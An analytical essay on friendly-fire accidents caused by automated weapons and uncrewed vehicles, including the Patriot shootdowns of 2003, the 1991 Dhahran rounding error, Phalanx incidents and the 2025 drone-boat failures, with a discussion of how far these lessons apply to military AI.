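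In semi-automatic mode, switching a launcher to ready only prepares it to fire, but in automatic mode the same action fires it if a missile track is already on the screen.

Patriot used two types of interceptor in 2003. The older PAC-2 explodes near its target, while the PAC-3 has to hit it. The battery sends a PAC-3 towards the target's predicted position, and the interceptor then uses its own seeker to find an object to hit.

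### How crews came to trust it

Hawley writes that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard and included it because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, some officers wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. Studies that Hawley worked on at the time suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

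His main criticism is that the mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where operators could influence the engagement logic while it was running. A leverage point might let a crew keep automatic fire against missiles from one direction and require approval for everything else. Without such options, a crew that wanted the speed of automatic fire had to accept nearly all of the computer's decisions.

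The Gulf War of 1991 made the Army much less cautious. President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scud missiles. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had shot down no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which Hawley attributes to classification errors in automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on that mode, but he says it had no effect. The Army later shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

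A series of the Army's own operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying tracks, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the programme had dealt with human performance. Developers looked for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence. Neither the software upgrades nor the training fully fixed the problem, and crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. An Army board of inquiry later described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

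Hawley's account calls for some care because it presents him as right and the Army as wrong. But the board's criticism of the culture matches his, and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 am on 23 March, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (British documents give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time.) The jet was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and launched an interceptor, which instantly killed the pilot and navigator, Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air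 Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

The Tornado, descending towards its base, met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but it was also one of the criteria for that classification, so the crew had less independent evidence than they might have thought.

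The Tornado's transponder had passed its check on the ground, and an RAF missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. However, the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely explanation, and learned that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were in the right positions. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used and the battery's second means of identifying them. Mode 1 might also have failed if the transponder had lost all power, but the Board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

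The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the other Tornado had a working transponder. A crew who knew that two jets were returning together would have had good reason to doubt the symbol. The same article says that the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which allowed it to fire only at targets identified as hostile. The order did not protect the Tornado once the computer had misidentified it.

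The Ministry of Defence summary gives little support to early reports that the Tornado had strayed outside its cleared zone. It states that the crew followed the published speed and height procedures, and it faults the planners for writing them without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

Accounts of how long the crew had are hard to reconcile. The Board gives them about one minute to decide, which is compatible with The Cove's figure of three minutes between the wrong classification and the loss of the aircraft. Hawley's 2007 review puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. He may be timing a shorter step, such as the interval between the computer's recommendation and the launch, but he does not explain the figure. The difference matters because the Board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path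 was changing. The crew could realistically have waited if they had a minute, but hardly if they had ten seconds.

The two governments also explained the loss differently. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British Board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors and criticised the rules. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British explanation is more useful, because a system that depends on every friendly transponder working will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

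### Which mode was the battery in?

The British summary says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working without a proper link to headquarters. FlightGlobal reported this as "autonomous mode". Either phrase could easily lead a reader to conclude that the machine had fired by itself. But the summary also says that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" and discusses how long they had to decide, which would make little sense if the launch had been automatic. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) states that the battery needed human approval for each engagement and that the operator gave it.

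Other evidence suggests that Patriot batteries were operating automatically. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders found a way for batteries to "remain" in automatic mode with an added safeguard, so at least some must have been using that mode before.

Both accounts can be true if the mode depended on the type of target. Hawley describes the batteries in the later F/A-18 case as in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". This suggests that a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles but still need approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile, which is what the Tornado appeared to be. No published source confirms that the Tornado battery had these settings, but the evidence on balance suggests that a person approved the shot that killed Main and Williams, relying on the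 computer's wrong classification.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, the same type of radar-seeking missile that had hit an American radar in 1991, and damaged the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's statement that the pilot fired after the radar locked on. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says that the battery had locked on "in preparation for firing a missile", which is not in Central Command's statement. A lock does not prove that a launch was about to follow.

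In this case a human made the wrong identification and endangered a Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board says that the Americans in the air thought the battery was an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have taken it for an Iraqi launcher and "did the right thing".

By then, aircrews had reason to fear American radars too. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Lambeth, who reported that "more than a few" crews had dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred violently and called the controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock. The pilot near Najaf may not have known whose radar it was, but frequent false alarms from a friendly weapon give pilots a motive to shoot first. Once the battery had lost its radar, the troops it was protecting had less cover against real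 missiles.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look at each track before anything could fire. The launchers were on standby on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala, back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came to ready. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, switched on its seeker and found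 White's jet instead. MIT Technology Review reports that two PAC-3s killed him.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Standby gave a human the chance to prevent the launch, because with the launchers at ready the batteries would have fired at the false track without any order. The director did not realise that they had this chance, since nothing in the wording of the order suggested that it was a decision to kill.

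Central Command's published summary gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

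The accounts of the order may differ less than they seem to. If bringing the launchers to ready was enough to fire them, a brief official summary could have described the order to ready them as an order to fire. Hawley's version is probably the better guide to what happened at the command post, because it is more specific and his team read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the case.

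It is less clear what the radars had detected. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. The computers could then have produced false targets and matched them with real aircraft nearby. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, similarly writes that radars following the same aircraft at close quarters produced false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". On this view both accounts are partly right, because the radars were following White's jet but the computers gave it the path of a missile. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he wrote that it had reported a false track and the interceptor had then found the jet by chance.

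If interference between the radars was the cause, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the interference may have produced both. The crews and the command centre treated the two reports as independent.

A false track does not fully explain the hit on the F/A-18. Scharre says Army investigators never established why the interceptor struck it. Postol argued that in both shootdowns the interceptors had turned sharply towards aircraft whose paths were quite different from those of the expected targets. He saw this as a separate fault in the homing system, but he had no access to the classified evidence, so his account remains a hypothesis.

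The official inquiries disagreed on blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, because he doubted that the crew ever knew they had fired at a jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the Central Command investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, without giving details. In the end, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

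After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made a third shootdown less likely, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm it might have done.

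The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as a replacement for the standby arrangement. While Weapon Safe is on, an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement, so the order to bring launchers to ready no longer has two meanings.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were friendly fire. Ding gives 25 percent, counting the F-16 incident as a twelfth engagement, although no Patriot fired. Neither figure measures the danger to a single flight, which was very small, as the earlier base-rate calculation shows.

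The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that IFF performed poorly. The second was that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably exchange data or match one another's tracks, which left a battery "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries were working beneath many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

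It also judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Some scepticism is reasonable given the inflated claims of 1991, but the evidence was better this time because the Board required observations from other sensors. The targets were easier to hit than the Scuds in that they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight. However, their short range made them harder to hit, as did the coalition's aim of hitting them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

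Patriot stopped nine missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft. Protecting the F/A-18 might have meant stopping fewer missiles, since a slower procedure than automatic fire could have let a real one through. The case for such a trade-off is much weaker for the Tornado, which Patriot misidentified as an anti-radiation missile. None of the nine missiles was of that kind, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have affected any of the interceptions. Narrower criteria might have exposed a battery to an unexpected type of radar-seeking missile, but the Board of Inquiry judged that the known Iraqi threat did not justify the broad criteria in use.

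The protection that Patriot batteries provide still matters. In June 2025, American and Qatari batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against an Iranian ballistic missile attack without American or Qatari casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). The announcement does not specify whether the batteries were in automatic mode, but the shortage of time that led crews to use automatic fire in 1991 remains.

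### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on military AI often cite these shootdowns. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses them to introduce the new kinds of mistake that computers may bring. Ding argues that lessons from older military automation "can directly apply" to AI, while accepting that the technologies differ. The comparison fits some parts of the 2003 events better than others.

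The Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were so broad that the Tornado met them, and the computer could not detect that the case was unusual. A learned classifier could make the same mistake if its training data contained many missiles from around the world and few friendly jets descending with failed transponders. It might also do better, because developers could train it on features that are hard to write into rules, such as two aircraft flying home together. This would help only if the data included enough friendly aircraft that look like missiles, and such cases are rare.

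Hand-written rules can also fail in new surroundings, though people usually discuss distribution shift as a machine learning problem. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close to other radars. If interference did produce the false track, the software failed because its designers and testers had not prepared for that kind of deployment, and a learned system in the same place would have received the same corrupted signals.

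The crew is short of time mainly because of the missile's speed and the range at which the radar first detects it, and how the software classifies a target has little effect. Better software might classify a target sooner and leave the crew longer to check, but they would still need other information to check it against. In the Tornado case the crew had no transponder reply and no proper link to headquarters, so a few more seconds might not have helped unless they showed more of the jet's flight path, which was changing.

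Both shootdowns also involved a setting or fault that the people responsible could not see or did not have in mind. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was silent, and in the other shootdown the tactical director did not have the automatic mode in mind. In principle, both are easy to display with a warning light in the cockpit and a permanent mode indicator at the command post. An AI-enabled system can have these problems too, but its model can also rely on an irrelevant feature of the target, which is harder to display because no single light can show it.

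The comparison is weakest on how the fault is found and corrected. The RAF Board could identify the criteria that were too broad, but a learned classifier has no written criteria to examine. The 2003 cases are also not evidence of how often a modern learned system would make such errors, because they involved different software and two events are a poor basis for a rate.

Scharre also warns that, with both kinds of software, identical machines may all make the same mistake in a situation where people would tend to make different ones, so a single flaw could cause friendly fire across a whole front. This is a serious concern for a large fleet of weapons that fire without approval. But the F/A-18 case suggests that differences between people protect against shared mistakes less than he implies. By Central Command's account, soldiers at two batteries and a command centre all reached the same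 wrong conclusion while looking at output from the same kind of system.

Although the system's rules were readable, its problems were not fixed quickly. The Army developed a software upgrade to correct many of the problems of 2003 and tested it with a unit that trained into the summer of 2006. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. A decade later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had never trained for.

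## Faults in guns, software and uncrewed vehicles that hurt their own side

Patriot's deadliest failure for American soldiers came twelve years before the 2003 shootdowns, when a battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit an Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97 people. It killed more Americans than any other attack of the Gulf War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery's computer had lost track of the Scud because of a rounding error in how it handled time.

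### A tenth of a second in binary

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated the failure and explained in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) how the system tracked missiles. When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would be next. The computer then drew a "range gate" around that position and ignored radar echoes from anywhere else. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud.

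The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third has in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was

0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

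This is about 0.000000095 too small, an error of roughly one part in a million. But there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so by then the converted time was slow by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this error moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
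| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that a Scud travels 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives its speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. That took about 20 hours, and the shift after 100 hours was five times as large.

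Skeel noticed that a slow clock should not have caused this. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the interval. For pulses one second apart, the error would be about a microsecond, and a Scud moves less than two millimetres in that time.

He learned that programmers had modified the old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer sometimes subtracted a rounded time from an accurate one. If t₁ is the true time of the earlier pulse and t₂ that of the later one, the calculated interval was

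t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The last term is the error, and it grows for as long as the system stays on. If the programmers had left the cruder conversion in place everywhere, the two errors would have almost cancelled. Skeel's only stated source for this account is "further inquiries", and GAO does not mention it. But it explains why the error became so large, which GAO's simpler account does not.

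### Why the fix came too late

The rounding error had little effect in the conditions Patriot's designers had planned for. They expected the system to fight aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound in Europe, and to move after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

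The Army had little data on how its own batteries performed. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders did not attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach the 50 percent limit after 20 hours (8 × 50 / 20).

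Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. But they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office told users that a software change was coming and that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not specify how long was too long.

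Alpha Battery, which defended Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February, so its crew must have last started it on about the day of the message. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange wartime transport.

The vague message seems a worse failure than the slow delivery. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so telling crews to do this every few hours would have removed the danger without any new software. Installing each new version meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. The officials who wrote the message knew about the fault but didn't know how crews were using the system, and the crews didn't realize that running it for so long was dangerous.

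The rounding error explains why the battery did not engage the missile. With an accurate clock, it would probably have fired, but it might still not have saved the 28 soldiers. The congressional investigation described earlier credited Patriot with very few successful interceptions in that war, and Skeel also mentions serious doubts about its ability to hit Scuds.

The fault was in the calculation that determined which radar echoes Patriot's computer examined, so replacing the system's written rules with a learned classifier would not have prevented this failure. Even a perfect classifier would have received data from the wrong part of the sky. A short test would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only after long use. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems of this kind.

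### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a yearly exercise at the Lohatla training base in the Northern Cape. The army said 15 others were injured, according to Mail & Guardian's *Nine soldiers killed in shooting accident* (2007), although other early reports gave 11 or 14. The gun was a computerised, twin-barrelled Oerlikon that fired 35-millimetre shells.

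Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, describe the gun as swinging wildly and spraying high-explosive shells around a firing position that held five guns. They report that it emptied two 250-round magazines and that an officer risked her life trying to stop it, but failed. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) describes a burst lasting an eighth of a second before the ammunition ran out. These accounts are incompatible, since firing 500 shells in that time would require a rate of 4,000 shells a second. The officer's attempt, which both reports mention, suggests a longer burst or several short ones, because no one could have reacted in time if a single short burst did all the harm.

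The army's spokesman, Brigadier General Kwena Mangope, favoured a mechanical explanation. He said, in remarks quoted in MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, that the gun appeared to have jammed before "some sort of explosion", and had then opened fire uncontrollably. Others suspected the software. A critic quoted in the same article said that South Africa's arms procurement agency had often rushed programmes in the 1990s because it funded them one year at a time. He would not have been surprised if it had taken shortcuts in testing the gun's upgrades. His remarks give a reason to check for a software fault but don't show that there was one.

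The gun could kill its own crews only if it fired when nobody wanted it to and its barrels were pointing at people. A jam and an explosion could explain the firing, but not why the barrels swung. Either a wrong command from the computer or a broken part in the machinery that turns the gun could explain the swinging. The mechanical and software explanations could therefore both be partly right.

*Investigation into military accident under way* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that a board of inquiry led by a retired major general, Johan Jooste, had begun work by 17 October. The police opened a separate investigation. Mangope's explanation and the software theory were early guesses, not findings of either inquiry. None of these reports contains evidence that the gun's computer had selected the soldiers as targets, although some headlines called the gun a robot.

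### Phalanx: a burst at a decoy and a shot at the wrong end of a cable

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that American and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It fires 20-millimetre rounds, up to 3,000 a minute in older versions and 4,500 in newer ones. It has an automatic mode because a missile within its range may be seconds from impact.

On the same day as the Dhahran attack, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British warships off Kuwait. One fell into the sea. The other flew towards the American battleship USS Missouri at 605 knots, according to the US Naval History and Heritage Command's ship history, *Jarrett (FFG-33)*. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. During the attack, the Missouri also released chaff as a decoy. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode.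 The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck. One passed through a guest cabin, and the others bounced off, leaving dents. Nobody was hurt. The Navy's history of the Jarrett covers the missile attack in detail but omits the hits on the Missouri.

An early edition of the Department of Defense's report on the war's friendly-fire incidents, *TAB H*, attributed the burst to an "anomaly". A later edition, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, states that the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. The report was mainly about soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, so its writers had little reason to investigate the gun. They did not blame the Jarrett's crew, and automatic mode was a reasonable choice with a missile in the air. On this evidence the fault was in the machine,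 though not necessarily in a broken part. Chaff is meant to attract radar-guided weapons, and Phalanx is one. The gun may have worked as designed when a friendly ship's chaff drifted across its field of fire.

In October 1989, a Phalanx gun on the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired during gunnery practice about 80 miles off the Virginia coast. Projectiles or shrapnel hit the nearby assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. In its first account, the Navy left open whether the gun or its crew was at fault.

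Human error was much clearer on 4 June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the destroyer to shoot at, but the ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

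The first explanation was again a fault in the gun. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), published the next day, cited a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might be responsible. Japan's naval chief later blamed the crew and ruled out mechanical failure (Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*). In October, Japan's Defense Agency concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. It also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)).

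The crew knew that the aircraft was American, but the gun could not tell a target from the aircraft towing it, so safety depended on the timing of the order to fire. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind it in the first case and little more than half a second behind in the second. The American figure is more believable, because 23 seconds should have been enough for a careful crew, while half a second would have made the exercise extremely dangerous whatever the gunnery officer did.

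The manufacturer has since added cameras aligned with the barrel, so a crew can see what the gun is pointing at. These would probably have helped the Yugiri's crew, but they would have been less useful on the Jarrett, where the gun fired automatically and nobody had to look at the target first.

### Uncrewed vehicles near people

Most recent accidents of this kind have involved vehicles being tested. These vehicles rarely carry weapons, but a fast boat or aircraft can kill people by hitting them, and tests often bring crews close to machines that are not yet reliable.

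An older case caused more injuries than any of the drone accidents reported in 2025. On 16 November 2013 a BQM-74 target drone flew into the side of the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off southern California. Such drones imitate attacking aircraft or missiles so that crews can practise. USNI News (2014) published the Navy's investigation. According to Claims Journal's *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash* (2014), the drone broke through the hull, slightly injured two sailors and caused $30 million in damage. The Navy blamed both a malfunctioning control system and human error. Its investigators recommended administrative action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone. A crew that expects a drone to fly towards the ship may take longer to realise that it is out of control.

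On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. A switch that physically disconnected the engine during towing would have protected the captain in either case.

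Weeks later, during a Navy test of drone boats off the California coast, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat ran into it at speed. Video described by The Maritime Executive (2025) shows the moving boat hit a wave, ride over the other's foredeck and carry on. Neither boat had a crew, and the reports mention no injuries. Saronic made one boat and BlackSea Technologies made the other. Both are American companies that compete for Navy contracts.

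Reuters reporter David Jeans revealed the collision in August 2025 and identified the vessel in the June accident as another BlackSea boat. A person with direct knowledge told him that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The account comes from a single anonymous source, but it is plausible because a boat built by one company and controlled by another's software has more places where a command can go missing or arrive at the wrong time.

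The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and Jeans does not report that L3Harris's software caused the accidents. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

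### Anduril's failed tests

Anduril, an American defence company, makes drones and an autonomy system called Lattice that can control other companies' vehicles. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice failed to follow instructions during a Navy exercise and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Military personnel towed the boats in overnight, finishing at nine in the morning.

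In a follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors complained of repeated safety and security violations and said Anduril had misguided the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes their warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

Both could be right. The exercise apparently ended without injuries, but the sailors were warning about what might happen next time. Stopping is usually sensible when a boat cannot carry out its instructions, and probably safer than continuing at speed. But a stopped boat can drift into the path of others, as the July collision showed, and someone has to retrieve it. If a dozen boats stop together at night, the sailors sent to tow them have to work beside machines whose software has just failed.

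Reuters reported in November 2025 that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests that month. It also described problems with the company's Ghost reconnaissance drones, including in Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril blamed one Ghost X failure on a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem. Army Major Geoffrey Carmichael said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold. Soldiers in Ukraine complained that Ghost struggled when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation.

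In a statement quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril argued that journalists had taken "a small handful of alleged setbacks" at tests and experiments out of context and presented them as evidence of a broader failing. Companies do run tests partly to find faults, and a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without the number of successful runs. But these points don't answer the sailors' complaint about the safety of the people at the exercise. The danger depends on how close people are to a prototype as well as how often it fails, and even a rare failure can kill someone who is towing it.

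Lattice and the drone boats' control systems are modern autonomy software, but none of these reports attributes an accident to a learned model. The reported causes are ordinary faults, such as an unintended engine command, poor communication between programs, a bad software configuration and a faulty rotor. The capsizing is the only 2025 accident reported to have put a person in the water, and the captain apparently escaped serious injury.

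Machine-learning software may still have contributed without anyone reporting it. From the shore, a boat that stops because its vision model classified a wave as an obstacle looks much the same as one that has lost its radio link. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of what the sensors detected, what the model output and which commands the boat received. The American Patriot crews had no such record of their own system in 1991, and the Army learned of the clock error only because the Israelis had kept one.

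## When units do not share the same picture of the battle

No single radar covers a whole battle. A ship's radar cannot detect low aircraft beyond the horizon, a fighter's radar points mostly forwards, and hills can hide part of the sky from a missile battery. Forces therefore connect their units by radio to give every crew a shared picture, which is a common set of tracks and identities built from what each unit detects. If this picture is wrong or incomplete, a crew can fire on a friend even when its own radar is working.

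### One aircraft, several tracks

Each unit makes its own tracks and sends them to the others over a data link. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, explains how the US Navy's Link 11 did this in the 1980s. Each ship had its own block of four-digit numbers. When its radar picked up an aircraft, the ship gave the track one of these numbers and kept sending the aircraft's course, speed, height and IFF reply to the other units. Crews on different ships could then use the same number for the same aircraft, as long as everyone followed the rules.

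With the newer Link 16, aircraft and ships also report their own position and identity, so a friendly jet can still show up as friendly if its IFF fails. Ships with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) also share radar data precise enough to aim a missile. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces CEC to a programme for coordinating a fleet's air defence that the Navy began in 1977.

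Suppose two ships are following the same jet, and a computer has to work out whether their two tracks are one object. A simple method is to compare positions, speeds and heights and merge tracks that differ by less than a set limit. If the jet flies at 250 metres a second, a report that arrives four seconds late puts it 1,000 metres behind its true position. If the second ship's radar is misaligned by half a degree, that adds about 870 metres of error at a range of 100 kilometres. The two tracks could then be up to 1,870 metres apart. At that distance, a one-kilometre limit would make the computer show two aircraft. Raising the limit to three kilometres would correctly merge the tracks, but it would also merge two jets flying two kilometres apart.

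Either mistake can change how an aircraft is identified. When one jet appears as two tracks, the computer may attach the IFF reply to only one of them, so the other looks like an unknown aircraft flying alongside. When the computer merges a friendly jet with a nearby missile, the missile may get the friendly label or the jet may get the hostile one. If a link drops out, a unit may keep showing the last label it received, or open a new track without a label when the aircraft reappears. With mismatched software, one system may send an identity in a form that the other cannot process, so the operator sees "unknown" even though the sender marked the aircraft as friendly.

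A network can also spread a track that matches no real object. One of the radars feeding Washington's air defence network once produced a "mirror track", a copy of a harmless aircraft's transponder signal in a place where there was no aircraft. The system automatically turned cameras towards it to check, but human error made the problem worse and the capital had an air defence scare (TWZ's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense*).

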